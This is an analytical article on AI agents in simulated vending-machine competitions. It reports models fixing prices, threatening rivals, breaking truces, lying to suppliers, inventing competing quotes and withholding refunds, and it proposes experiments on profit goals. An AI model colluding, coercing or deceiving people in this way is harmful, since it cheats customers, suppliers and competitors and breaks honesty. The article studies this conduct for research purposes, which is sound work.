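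*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reported that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited Andon Labs' results to claim that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman is not a neutral source, but Andon Labs later confirmed part of his claim. In its June runs, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

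Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than earlier Claude models but performed worse. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs did not find it lying or trying to control competitors, as the earlier models had. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also enforced agreements with threats, telling one competitor that a price war would ruin that competitor first because Opus 4.8 and its partner had much larger reserves.

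The threat is as consistent with pursuing absolute profit as with spite toward a rival. In the example, the prospect of a price war makes undercutting a cartel unprofitable. It would be harder to explain by profit alone why an agent continued the price war after the competitor had no chance of giving way, unless the agent hoped to have the location to itself.

When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, it tended to mention the risk of punishment in its written reasoning. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The difference could matter in markets with weaker enforcement, where fear of punishment would restrain an agent less.

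Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations. Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later in that run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Andon Labs had only five runs, so it also ran other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But messages about coordination also made up a larger share of its emails, more than twice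 the share for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 also planned to gain power over a competitor by becoming its wholesaler. Suppose an agent buys cans for $1 and resells them to a competitor for $1.50. The agent earns 50 cents on every can. If the competitor has no other supplier, the agent also gains some control over its prices, because the competitor can't profitably charge less than $1.50. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had used similar leverage. Such control is useful even to an agent that is trying only to increase its bank balance and has no reward for market share or for beating competitors.

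The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they weren't real. Such a model might be more honest with real money and customers, but it might also mistake a real shop for a simulation. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that such refusals depend more on how easy a behaviour is to detect than on how much harm it would do, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

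### Opus 5 and the $11,182

The July round put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished this competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure actually comes from the version without competitors. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five solo runs, which put it at the top of that leaderboard. The two sets of results look quite different:

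| Model | Test | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Alone, average of five runs | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Arena | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Arena | About $3,200 |

Opus 5 came second in the Arena, so a widely repeated headline saying that it had colluded "to win" is wrong if winning means finishing first. It earned about $4,200 less in the Arena than alone, presumably because competitors took customers and pushed down prices. Futurism's average of just over $8,000 for the older Opus 4.6 is also a solo result, but readers could mistake it for an Arena result because the article goes on to describe the cartel there.

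The July agents made agreements and broke them. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of truces each model joined, because a model that joins more truces has more chances to break one. Opus 5 once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and plans to divide up the products.

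Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs and invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said five days before the results drew attention that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two claims are compatible, because a model may deceive less than its predecessors in a laboratory's own tests and still deceive people in a simulation that rewards deception.

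### Did the cartels pay?

The final rankings give little support to the idea that collusion wins. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five runs and finished behind both competitors, including GPT-5.5, which refused every invitation. In July, the model that broke the most truces came second.

Refusing to join a cartel can be profitable. In the example with three machines, if two agree on $2 and the third charges $1.90, the third earns $81 a day and the other two earn nothing. An agent with no scruples might therefore turn down an invitation and benefit from its rivals' high prices. GPT-5.5's record could reflect honesty, good business sense or both.

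Ordinary competence also varied so much that it could easily hide any effect of collusion. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, losing more than $9,000 in one run. It also paid suppliers roughly twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its Coke well above competitors' prices after customers had stopped buying. Colluding to add a few cents to the price of each can would not make up for these mistakes.

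To find out whether collusion raises profits, a researcher would have to run the same models with and without the ability to email each other. If the cartels work, profits should be lower without email. The Arena results so far compare different models, which vary in much more than their willingness to collude.

### Changing the words of the goal

The wording of a prompt can change how agents compete even when the goal, absolute profit, stays the same. In an experiment reported in 2024 by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated duopoly. The researchers told all the agents to maximize long-run profit, said nothing about collusion and didn't let them communicate. Prices still settled above the competitive level. They were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability, and lower when it included a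 statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examines the broader question of whether telling a model to pursue profit makes it more permissive about misconduct. Based on 3,600 trials in fictional corporate scenarios, it argues that such mandates induce alignment failures. Here, too, the researchers gave the models the goal in a prompt rather than training them on it.

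It is hard to find a language-model experiment that changes only whether the reward is absolute or relative within the same market. El and Zou used only a head-to-head reward, and the Arena uses only a bank balance. Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of the reward, because they also differ in the models, the task and whether there was any training.

A small change to the Arena would provide such a test. Researchers could tell each model in some runs to finish with as much money as possible, and in others to finish as far as possible ahead of its competitors' average. Each goal would need several wordings, because a phrase about undercutting can change prices by itself. A model may also treat "as much money as possible" as a contest if it recognizes the setup as a benchmark with a leaderboard, so it would help to ask each model afterwards to describe how it was being scored.

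Researchers could test whether an agent is pursuing its own profit or a lead over its competitors by letting it pay to harm a competitor on the last day of the year, when nobody can retaliate or change prices any more. Suppose each of three agents can secretly pay $2 to destroy $5 of one competitor's money. An agent that cares only about its own balance should refuse, since it would lose $2. An agent rewarded for its lead over the average of the other two should accept, because its own balance falls by $2 and the average falls by $2.50. This would be a better measure than whether agents propose cartels, because either goal can lead an agent to propose one.

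Such a test would show how models respond to a stated goal. To find out what a model learns from a reward, researchers would have to train two copies of one model in the same market, rewarding one for its balance and the other for its lead, and then offer both the same chance to pay to damage a rival, using a neutral prompt. If only the copy rewarded for its lead paid, it would have learned to prefer relative success even when the prompt didn't ask for it.
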